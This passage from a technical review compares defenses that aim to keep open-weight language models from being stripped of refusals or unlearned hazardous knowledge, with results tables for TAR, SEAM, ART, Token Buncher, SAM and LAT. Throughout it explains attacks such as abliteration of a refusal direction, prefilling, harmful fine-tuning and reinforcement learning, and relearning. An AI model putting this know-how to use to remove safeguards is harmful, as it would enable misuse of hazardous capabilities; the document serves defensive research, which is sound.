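In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tuned the attack to each defense by choosing the learning rate and schedule that worked best for the attacker. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to one billion weights after removing the most medical fifth of the training text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers the attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's prediction error on such papers.

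| Defense, one-billion-weight models | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million |
| The same, followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering out documents, with active suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million |

After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER adds one step that raises the model's prediction error on some of the removed medical documents. It simulates no attack, but it increased the attacker's work over filtering alone, and the increase grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold. RMU, the unlearning method that served as a weak baseline for TAR, added little when Glarou and Jaggi applied it after training.

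The attack in the first row is about three thousand times smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' attack, so filtering looks far weaker here. Much of the difference probably comes from the measure. A model can predict medical papers better as soon as it learns their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer questions about their content. DETER's lead also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering but ended level with token filtering.

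O'Brien and colleagues also found that models trained on filtered data could answer biosecurity questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so an attacker could supply the missing knowledge through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which a model can show without learning specific facts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defenses but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

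### Does simulating an attacker make a defense generalize worse?

*TamperBench* reimplemented seven defenses and ran the same attacks on each, so their results can be compared. The table shows average harmfulness after the malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Defense | What its training simulates | Harmfulness after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.85 |
| TAR | 64 steps of fine-tuning | 0.79 |
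| Booster | One step of fine-tuning | Within 0.04 of no defense |
| SDD | Nothing | Within 0.04 of no defense |
| RSN-Tune | Nothing | Within 0.04 of no defense |
| CRL | Attacks on activations, in the full method | Within 0.04 of no defense |
| Targeted Vaccine | Small disturbances to activations | At least 0.70, with capability destroyed |
| CTRL | Nothing | At least 0.70, with capability destroyed |

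TAR and Booster did no worse than SDD and RSN-Tune. TAR did slightly better, but not on the other two models. Differences this small also arise between models with no special defense. After the same attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version averaged 0.84.

The failures of defenses that don't simulate an attacker show that these methods can still depend on assumptions about the attacker. SDD, for example, teaches the model to respond to harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant answers, such as instructions for making coffee. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker who makes harmful answers more likely must make these irrelevant ones less likely, and so damages the model's general abilities. *TamperBench* reproduced some of this damage in small attacks, but its full search found settings that made SDD's model harmful without losing more than 10% of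 its capability. SDD's assumption about the effects of fine-tuning failed much as a simulated attack does when it is too narrow.

The comparison has several weaknesses, including its labels. CRL, introduced in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), is designed to move the model's activations on harmful requests away from those on harmless ones. Its core needs no attacker, but the full version trains a small attack module inside the network to find harmful activations that look harmless. CRL was also designed to resist prompts and manipulated inputs, not fine-tuning. RSN-Tune was designed with harmless fine-tuning in mind, and *TamperBench* found no benefit from it even with the original code. CTRL's collapse in capability had little to do with its method, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data mixture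 was just as damaging.

A strong attack that leaves almost every defended model as harmful as the undefended one also hides which defense would have covered more kinds of attack at a smaller budget. More importantly, neither Zloczower and colleagues nor *TamperBench* ran each defense's simulated attack at the same budget as the test attack, so the high harmfulness scores can't show how much of the failure was overfitting to the simulated attacker.

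Comparisons within one method come closer to isolating the effect of simulation, and the results are mixed. TAR and MLAC both protected much better with simulated fine-tuning runs than without. O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with and without LAT, which simulates disturbances to activations, and found that the two versions generally performed about the same, though LAT helped somewhat against certain attacks on the model's input. Only TAR and MLAC simulate long fine-tuning runs, so these results suggest that simulation helps when it resembles the later attack, though TAR's gain came with a large loss of capability.

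The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that simulating an attacker makes a defense generalize worse. Against strong attacks, simulating a single step or a small disturbance seems to make little difference either way. Data filtering lasted longer than circuit breaking with LAT, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because filtering also changes what the model knows. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* likewise attributes the failures to knowledge that remains in defended models, and argues that robust protection must remove it. Simulation and filtering can also be combined. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking with LAT to a filtered model, the model became more resistant to disturbances of its activations, but any improvement against fine-tuning was slight.

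## Attacks of a kind the defense never simulated

Most of the attacks described so far fine-tune the model, and so do the attacks that TAR, Booster and PATCHER simulate. Someone who has the weights can also remove refusals without training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM, both built to resist fine-tuning, against two such methods.

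Abliteration relies on the finding that many chat models represent refusal largely along a single direction in their internal activations. The attacker estimates that direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then edits the weights to remove it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, as if the model had already agreed, and lets it continue, without changing the weights.

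Kuo and colleagues trained their own refusal versions of both defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with TAR simulating 4 to 16 steps of fine-tuning. On BeaverTails, a standard set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR, compared with 13% to 85% for the undefended model. SEAM therefore gave little protection against abliteration, while TAR seemed to give a good deal, even though it had never simulated this attack.

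Prefilling alone was much less effective, succeeding 6% of the time against SEAM and 9% against TAR. It had more effect on smaller models. Against SEAM on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, prefilling alone succeeded 20% of the time, abliteration alone 41%, and the two together 80%.

### What best-of-96 scoring measures

The abliteration figures come from 96 edited copies of each model, one for every combination of 32 layers and three strengths. A request counts as a success for the attacker if *any* of the 96 copies answers it harmfully. This reasonably measures what a patient attacker could extract, but no single copy is that harmful. Kuo and colleagues therefore also tested fewer copies, choosing the edits either at random or by how well they worked on a separate set of prompts.

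| Test set and defense | No attack | One random edit | One selected edit | Ten selected edits | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 4% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 5% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 30% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

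SEAM fails however you read this table. One well-chosen edit was enough to defeat it on two of the three test sets, and that edit lowered SEAM's general-knowledge score only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the attacker still had a capable model.

The result for TAR on BeaverTails is much weaker. The best single edit reached 6%, compared with 5% with no attack, and the rate rose to 26% only with many more tries. More tries also give the automated judge more chances to make a mistake. For example, a hypothetical judge that wrongly flagged 0.3% of refusals, independently each time, would report a success on 25% of requests after 96 tries. A fair control would also give the unedited model 96 tries.

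TAR's figures are inconsistent elsewhere too. The paper's main results give 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench for what should be the same 96-edit attack, instead of 68% and 77%. On a small Gemma model, abliteration succeeded 76% of the time against TAR and 93% with no defense, so whatever protection TAR gave on Llama largely did not carry over. TAR's Llama model also scored 47.4% on general knowledge, versus 68.0% for the undefended model, and that damage alone may have lowered the attack success rate.

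### Simulating abliteration as well

The obvious fix is to include the missing attack in training. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which uses abliteration as its inner loop. The developer estimates the refusal direction at every layer, finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely, and edits a copy of the model at that layer. The outer loop then changes the original weights to make harmful answers less likely in the edited copy. Like TAR, ART uses a first-order gradient.

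ART was compared with other defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

| Defense | What its training simulates | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | Nothing | 75.8% | 87% |
| SEAM | Nothing | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | Small disturbances to activations | 56.8% | 79% |
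| TAR | Fine-tuning | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | Abliteration | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM with ART | Abliteration | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | Fine-tuning and abliteration | 43.0% | 67% |

TAR's figure is 83% in this experiment, up from 26% in the first. This experiment used a different judge and a different set of BeaverTails requests, and the undefended model's figure also rose, but only from 85% to 99%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Developers therefore shouldn't count on the apparent resistance to abliteration that TAR showed in the first experiment.

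In the table, protection matches the simulated attack fairly closely. ART cut the success of abliteration by 34 points but did not reduce that of fine-tuning. TAR cut the success of fine-tuning by 26 points and that of abliteration by 16. Vaccine reduced both by about 20 points, perhaps because it trains against disturbances to the activations in any direction, and abliteration changes the activations. RepNoise and SEAM, which simulate no attack, protected less than Vaccine and TAR against both attacks. If simulating one attack made a model more vulnerable to others, TAR should have done worse than RepNoise and SEAM against abliteration, but it did better.

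Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found that defenses against abliteration were similarly one-sided, giving little or no protection against harmful fine-tuning. They attacked seven defended versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model with 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The defended models then scored between 0.705 and 0.790 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. ART scored 0.762 after fine-tuning but only 0.049 under the worst abliteration attack, where the undefended model scored 0.832. However, ART's version of this model also tended to dodge questions, which lowers the score.

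The last row of Kuo and colleagues' table is the best evidence that simulations can be combined. TAR with ART resisted abliteration about as well as ART alone and resisted fine-tuning slightly better than TAR alone, so combining them did not undo the protection from either. ART with SEAM, however, was 13 points worse against abliteration than ART alone. Each of these figures seems to come from one trained model, so the smaller differences may be noise.

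ART remains weak even against the attack it simulates. A 65% success rate is still high enough to be useful to an attacker. On the small Gemma model, ART reduced abliteration's success rate only from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. One likely reason is that each update trains against a single edit at one layer, whereas the attacker needs only one success in 96. In terms of the gap defined earlier, ART scores low against the simulated attack, which is a different problem from overfitting to it.

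Brugere and colleagues also retrained ART on eight models and attacked it with variants of abliteration. On Qwen2.5-7B, the results look like overfitting. ART lowered harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.16 under plain abliteration, but only from 0.85 to 0.60 under Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for the best way to abliterate a model. Under prefilling, harmfulness was higher with ART (0.30) than with no defense (0.10). The pattern disappears in the average over all eight models, where ART lowered harmfulness only from 0.46 to 0.37 under plain abliteration, but from 0.82 to 0.37 under Heretic. Testing only Qwen2.5-7B would therefore have led a developer to the wrong conclusion about which attack ART handles best.

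### Harmful reinforcement learning

TAR, Booster and PATCHER simulate supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies harmful answers and the model learns to reproduce them. An attacker can also fine-tune with reinforcement learning, supplying only harmful questions. The model writes several answers to each, a second model scores how harmful they are, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

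Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same hardware for similar lengths of time. On Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning took about 50 minutes on two GPUs. The model then gave harmful answers to 78.6% of one set of requests and still solved 89.2% of school mathematics problems, almost the same as before. After supervised fine-tuning at a common learning rate, it gave 65.5% harmful answers, and its mathematics score fell to 33.2%. The data may explain part of this difference, because supervised training makes the model copy the dataset's answers, good or bad, while reinforcement learning builds on what the model already writes.

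A defense against supervised fine-tuning may not cover an attack that uses reinforcement learning, for two reasons. First, supervised training pulls the model toward a fixed set of answers, so a developer can simulate the path of training reasonably well. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to simulate because the model generates its own training text, which changes as the model changes. Second, a defense that makes particular harmful answers hard to learn may do little against harmful answers that the attacker never had to write down.

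Feng and colleagues attacked four existing defenses with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. The table gives averages over the four algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, for the same set of requests.

| Defense | Harmful answers after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| RepNoise | 74.8% |
| SEAM | 67.7% |
| CTRAP | 67.7% |
| Booster | 55.9% |
| Token Buncher | 0.6% |

The first four defenses failed, but the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was the reason, because it includes no supervised attack on the same defended models. In Kuo and colleagues' test, RepNoise and SEAM barely slowed supervised fine-tuning either. Booster, which simulates one step of supervised fine-tuning, did best of the four, so there is again no sign that simulating the wrong attack is worse than simulating none. TAR was not in the comparison.

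Token Buncher, their own defense, targets what reinforcement learning needs, which is variety. In one common algorithm, the training signal for answer *i* in a group is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's harmfulness score and *R̄* and *σ<sub>R</sub>* are the group's mean and standard deviation. If the model writes practically the same refusal every time, every score equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. Feng and colleagues prove that the attacker's gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the model's average entropy, so it vanishes as the answers become predictable.

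Simply minimizing entropy on known harmful questions didn't carry over well to new ones, and the attack still reached 42.5%. Token Buncher therefore uses reinforcement learning too, with low entropy as the reward, so the model trains on a wide range of its own answers. It also trains the model to scatter the small remaining probability at random over other tokens. An attack that moves probability away from the refusal then amplifies the noise and tends to produce gibberish.

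Token Buncher's training never runs a harmful attack, so it belongs with the defenses that simulate no attacker. It withstood 500 steps of reinforcement learning, more varied sampling, and an attacker who rewarded high entropy directly. Attack questions involving role-play and invented scenarios raised harmful answers to about 14%, but adding some of those questions to the defense's training brought the figure back below 1%. TAR had needed the same kind of repair when its training left out one order of the data, so a defense can depend on what its developer thought to include whether or not it simulates an attacker.

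Token Buncher's objective is also nearly the reverse of TAR's. TAR's biosecurity version tries to keep entropy on hazardous text as high as possible after an attack, while Token Buncher tries to make it low on harmful questions before one. Whether a single model could do both is an open question. Feng and colleagues did combine Token Buncher with SEAM, and found that when an attacker began with supervised fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers but lost much of its ability. They acknowledge that such an attacker can still get answers that are harmful in tone.

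### False claims and narrow ones

A developer could fairly object that TAR and SEAM were presented only as defenses against fine-tuning. A safe's rating against drills is still correct if someone opens the safe by guessing the combination. On this view, Kuo and colleagues have found a separate problem, which is for others to solve.

The objection is right about what the tests refute. A claim is false if the defense breaks under attacks that its developers said it would withstand, which is what Qi and colleagues showed for RepNoise at the learning rates its developers had named. Abliteration doesn't make TAR's claim about fine-tuning false. It also says little about TAR's biosecurity version, since removing refusals can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. (Whether that version really lacks the knowledge is another matter.)

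But a true claim can be too narrow to be useful. A developer can reasonably leave out an attacker who trains a new model from scratch, because that attacker hardly needs the defended one. Leaving out an attack that takes fewer resources than the simulated ones is harder to justify, because attackers have good reason to switch to it. For this reason, Kuo and colleagues argue that the threat model of any open-weight defense should include abliteration and prefilling. The definition of overfitting used here also covers such attacks, even if the developer's stated scope excludes them.

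It is less clear how much of the failure is overfitting. The fine-tuning test in Kuo and colleagues' table can stand in for TAR's simulated attack. The model defended with TAR refused 49.6% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 17% after abliteration, a difference of 32.6 points. For the undefended model, the difference was 22.4 points. So abliteration with 96 tries is a stronger attack on Llama than this fine-tuning run, and only about 10 points of the 32.6 are specific to TAR.

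*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), a defense against abliteration, explicitly assumes that the attacker doesn't fine-tune and has no copy of the model from before the defense. It plants a decoy signal so that the attacker removes the wrong direction, and it simulates that removal in training. This cut the success of standard abliteration on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85% to 1.8%, but an attacker who estimated the direction repeatedly, which the threat model allows, got back to 65%. The paper reports this result, so its claim is narrow but not false. The assumption that the attacker has no earlier copy is the more restrictive one in practice, because anyone who hardens a model that is already public can't stop an attacker from downloading the original.

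Brugere and colleagues likewise left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison, partly because it "fails to differentiate defenses". That is a sensible reason to leave it out of a ranking, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that all seven defenses failed against it.

### What owners of open weights try first

Researchers have often treated fine-tuning as the main threat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, describes tamper resistance as resistance to harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the more powerful tool because it can teach a model new material as well as remove refusals, and jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in *TamperBench*. But fine-tuning requires harmful examples and some skill in choosing settings.

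People who publish modified models increasingly use an easier method. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Heretic, a tool that performs abliteration with a single command, first appeared in the data in November 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, it accounted for 54% of new original models, and the number published each month had risen from about 89 to about 338.

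These counts are rough because a language model sorted the entries without human checks, and there was no sign of how the safeguards had been removed from 21% of the originals. The counts also cover only published work. Someone who wanted a model's help with a weapon would have no reason to upload the modified model, and might well need to fine-tune it if it lacked the relevant knowledge. But for defenses that rely on refusals, abliteration is probably the first thing an owner of the weights would try.

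A developer who adds abliteration to the training still has to guess which version attackers will use. According to Young, Heretic's default method now adjusts the weights until the model's outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction. ART simulates the removal of one direction at one layer, so its simulation does not cover this method. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models and found that refusals had become harder to remove in some but not others, depending on both the method and the model. *Fool's Gold* (2026) changes the content that the model produces after refusals are removed, rather than trying to prevent the removal.

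The easiest option is to download a model that someone else has already modified. 10a Labs found that other users had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, often in formats that run on a home computer, and that these copies remain available when a site removes the original. A defense that stops most people who try Heretic therefore achieves little if one uploader defeats it with another method.

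## Unlearning trained to withstand relearning

Unlearning should withstand abliteration and prefilling better than refusal training does, provided that it removes the knowledge. But it may leave the knowledge in the weights and only stop the model from answering. TAR's biosecurity version tried to prevent this by simulating whole fine-tuning runs. Other developers have simulated much simpler attackers, which make one small change to the weights or activations.

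### Removed or hidden

If an unlearned model answers questions about the forgotten facts after an attacker fine-tunes it on them, the knowledge may have still been in its weights, or the model may have learned it from the attacker's data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished these cases by dividing the forgotten facts into two groups that reveal little about each other. The attacker trains the model on one group, and the tester asks it about the other. If the model can again answer questions about the second group, those facts were never removed from its weights.

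*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) reports that this test recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. Łucki et al. and Che et al. also found that modest extra training revives forgotten knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh et al., 2026) interprets these results as a sign that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge.

### The worst small change to the weights

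Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an older training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low throughout a small neighborhood. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The forget loss is low when the model has forgotten the chosen text, and the retain loss is low when it still does well on other text. The inner step searches for the weight change δ, of length at most ρ, that brings back as much of the forgotten text as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the text stays forgotten even after that change.

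Like Vaccine, the method finds the worst change with a linear approximation, which gives a single step of full length in the steepest direction:

$$\delta^{*}=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert_2},\qquad L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^{*})\approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert_2.$$

Training therefore penalizes steepness. If the forget loss is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, this penalty is the same as Booster's. As in TAR, the outer step ignores how δ* depends on the weights.

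The simulated attacker takes one very short step, of length ρ, using the defender's own forget data. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) uses the same value on models with seven billion weights, and lists AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 for all its experiments. By a rough calculation, AdamW's first step at that rate moves such a model about 0.8 (0.00001 times the square root of seven billion), or 80 times ρ. The simulated step does more damage for its length because it follows the steepest direction, but a real attack takes dozens of steps. Developers can't just raise ρ, because Fan and colleagues found that a value of 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself.

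The choice of forget loss creates another mismatch. Fan and colleagues mainly used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability π of each forgotten text relative to its probability π₀ under the original model. NPO's gradient is the gradient of log π multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}},$$

where β is a constant. Once π is far below π₀, *w* is close to zero and the NPO loss is nearly flat. The attacker minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, which has no such factor and may still be steep. SAM can therefore meet its objective without slowing the attacker much. Fan and colleagues did plot the ordinary prediction loss around their models and found it smoother with SAM, but they plotted it along two random directions, and an attacker follows the gradient.

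SAM helped against small attacks. The table gives the share of biosecurity questions that Zephyr-7B answered correctly, averaged over five random choices of attack data. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Relearning attack | NPO | NPO with random noise | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% | 50% |
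| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 59% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 58% | 41% |

The version in the middle column is a useful control because it replaces the worst weight change with random ones, so no simulated attacker searches for a weakness. It matched SAM at 40 examples and came close at 60. The search made the most difference when the attacker repeated the same 20 examples. SAM also beat plain NPO when the attacker fine-tuned on 60 unrelated examples, such as news articles or school mathematics, so its protection extended to data that the simulated attacker never used. But after fine-tuning on only 60 relevant examples, the SAM model answered more than half of the questions.

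### Disturbing the activations instead

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes its small change to the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, combined it with RMU, which unlearns by pushing the activations on hazardous text toward a fixed random vector. Yan and colleagues give the combined forget loss, which in simplified form is

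$$\lVert h_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}-c\,u\rVert_2^2,\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{predict}}(x;\,h_\theta+\delta).$$

Here *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the activation on hazardous text *x*, *u* is the random direction and *c* sets its length. The inner step finds the disturbance, of size at most ε, that most improves the model's predictions of the hazardous text. The outer step trains the model to reach the random target despite this disturbance. A second term keeps activations on harmless text close to the original model's.

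LAT's attacker has an advantage over someone who fine-tunes the model, because it can choose a different disturbance for every input, as an attacker of image classifiers can. But it is much weaker in another respect, since in the version Yan and colleagues tested, it could disturb only one layer, and only up to a fixed distance.

This training gave little protection against fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues used MUSE-Books, in which a model trained on the Harry Potter novels has to forget them while keeping what it knows from a fan encyclopedia. They scored how closely the model continued passages from the novels on a scale from 0 to 100, and the original model scored 99.7. After unlearning and then 50 steps of fine-tuning on 100 passages, RMU scored 91.9 and RMU with LAT scored 93.9. When the attacker had 200 passages, the scores were 33.8 and 75.3, so LAT did worse. However, LAT preserved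 far more of the model's other knowledge.

### Longer relearning attacks

Yan and colleagues also report that NPO with SAM undergoes "catastrophic collapse" under relearning. The term refers to the loss of the model's other knowledge, not to the return of the forgotten knowledge. Of the two scores below, one measures how well the model answers questions about the encyclopedia, and the other measures how well it answers questions about the novels.

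| Score | Original model | After unlearning | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia, NPO | 69.4 | 31.3 | 32.6 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Encyclopedia, NPO with SAM | 69.4 | 32.8 | 8.7 | 29.0 | 60.7 |
| Novels, NPO | 45.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.5 | 34.1 |
| Novels, NPO with SAM | 45.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 35.4 |

After 50 relearning steps, the attacker's model performs worse than before and has recovered none of the forgotten content. By 100 steps, most of its performance and most of the forgotten content have returned. SAM then has no advantage over plain NPO on questions about the novels, though the SAM model still reproduces somewhat less of their exact wording. A tester who stopped at 50 steps would have overrated both methods.

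Yan and colleagues suspect that SAM leaves the model in an unstable position, but their other results suggest that SAM is not the cause. In the attack with 100 passages, a version of NPO without SAM, trained to preserve the encyclopedia, fell from 30.3 to 6.0 at 50 steps, while NPO with SAM fell only to 18.4.

Their own method, PRISM, combines SAM with a second simulated attacker. They train a small classifier to recognize forgotten content from the model's activations, even when those activations are disturbed, and then train the model until its activations satisfy the classifier. PRISM also removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with preserving other knowledge. It kept the encyclopedia score at 46.6 after 50 steps. By 100 steps, its score on the novels was 33.0, about the same as plain NPO's. Removing SAM from PRISM hardly changed that score but raised the score for exact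 wording from 6.8 to 16.7. The simulated weight change therefore helped keep the exact text forgotten but did little for the knowledge in it.

Xiao and colleagues trained for much longer, with 100 passes over the attack data, and used Deeb and Roger's split. They also tested SAM with several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods in the table use CIR, which filters the most common directions out of each unlearning update. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction.

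| Method | Cybersecurity, without SAM | Cybersecurity, with SAM | Biosecurity, without SAM | Biosecurity, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never unlearned | 57.6% | | 64.0% | |
| NPO | 57.1% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.5% | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5% | 49.2% | 47.6% | 33.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 28.5% | 29.7% | 31.4% |

The model trained using NPO with SAM recovered all its cybersecurity knowledge, as measured on questions whose answers the attacker had never supplied, so SAM had only hidden that knowledge. Even so, the paper's summary that SAM helps little and inconsistently is a bit harsh. SAM gained 14.6 points in one case, though general knowledge fell by 6.5 points, and 8.7 in another. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, it beat the paper's own method on cybersecurity (28.5% against 31.6%). These numbers call for some caution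 because the row for MLP Breaking with SAM and no CIR has identical figures for two different datasets, which looks like a copying error.

### Test attacks that are not attacks

A poor test can make almost any method look durable. Chen and colleagues showed this by varying the attack on a small Llama model that had to forget a set of invented profiles. They measured extraction strength, which is near 1 when the model can complete an answer from its first few words and near 0 when it needs almost the whole answer. Their own method, FRP, zeroes about 3% of the weights in certain layers, choosing weights that matter more for the text to be forgotten than for the rest of the text. They did not test SAM or LAT.

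| Attack | RMU | NPO | FRP | Model never trained on the profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.109 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| Adagrad, 0.0001 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.083 |
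| AdamW, 0.00001, ten passes | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

RMU looks like the best of the three methods at the lowest learning rate, but it is by far the worst when that rate is doubled. Raising the rate another tenfold damages every model so badly that the differences between the methods disappear.

The same thing happened with optimizers. Chen and colleagues tried five at a learning rate of 0.0001 and concluded that three, including both forms of stochastic gradient descent, did not count as attacks. They discard any setting in which no method's score rises by at least 0.10. That rule also excludes AdamW, whose largest rise was 0.099, and leaves only Adagrad. Discarding such settings is sensible, and TAR's tests with stochastic gradient descent may deserve to be discarded too.

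The attacker's training data mattered just as much. On a larger Llama model, RMU's score was 0.034 before any attack. It rose to 0.058 when the attacker trained on the retained profiles and 0.075 with the forgotten ones, but to 0.810 with both. Training on both takes only slightly more steps than training on the retained profiles alone, so the extra steps can't explain most of the difference.

The last column of the table, like Deeb and Roger's split, helps separate recovered knowledge from new learning. A model that had never seen the forgotten profiles reached 0.365 after ten passes by learning them from the attack data. The FRP model reached 0.752, so FRP must have hidden much of what it seemed to remove. FRP is still better than RMU or NPO in every setting that passes the rule, but it lowered the model's usefulness score to 0.405, compared with 0.593 for a model trained without the profiles.

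Even with a good attack, tests on these profiles may overestimate a defense's robustness, because researchers first insert the profiles by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. The same applies to tests that insert the Harry Potter novels. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) avoids both datasets for this reason, citing Deeb and Roger's warning about tests on inserted knowledge.

### Attacks designed around the defense

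Two of the 2026 papers tested their methods against an adaptive attack. Xiao and colleagues propose minor component unlearning (MCU), which changes the model in directions where its activations normally vary little. Their adaptive attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model until its activations match those of the original. RepSelect also avoids the most common directions, by damping them in each unlearning update. Its adaptive attacker estimates those directions from separate data and damps them in its own updates, so that it changes the same part of the weights as the defense.

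| Defense and test | No attack | Plain fine-tuning | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCU, cybersecurity questions | 26% | 31.6% | 28.7% |
| MCU, biosecurity questions | 23–24% | 26.4% | 28.0% |
| RepSelect, biosecurity, Llama | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| RepSelect, biosecurity, Qwen | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| RepSelect, animal abuse, Llama | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| RepSelect, animal abuse, Qwen | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

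The MCU figures are accuracies, and the RepSelect figures are the average probability the model gives to each token of a correct or harmful answer. In five of the six rows, the adaptive attack recovered less than plain fine-tuning did.

Sondej and colleagues' results support the claim that their adaptive attack is weak, but not their broader conclusion that knowing how RepSelect works gives an attacker no advantage. The attack recovered almost nothing from the other unlearning methods either. RMU, for example, had lowered the probability of abusive answers on Qwen from 0.128 to 0.034, and the attack raised it only to 0.048. On biosecurity, several of the other methods had removed so little knowledge that there was hardly any to recover. The test would have been more informative if the attacker could choose how strongly to damp the common directions, including not at all, because such an attacker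 would never do worse than plain fine-tuning.

Xiao and colleagues' attack has a different problem, which is that it needs a copy of the original model, and anyone with that copy already has the knowledge. The attack is still a reasonable test of whether MCU's changes can be reversed, and the small rise on biosecurity suggests the two kinds of attack reveal slightly different things.

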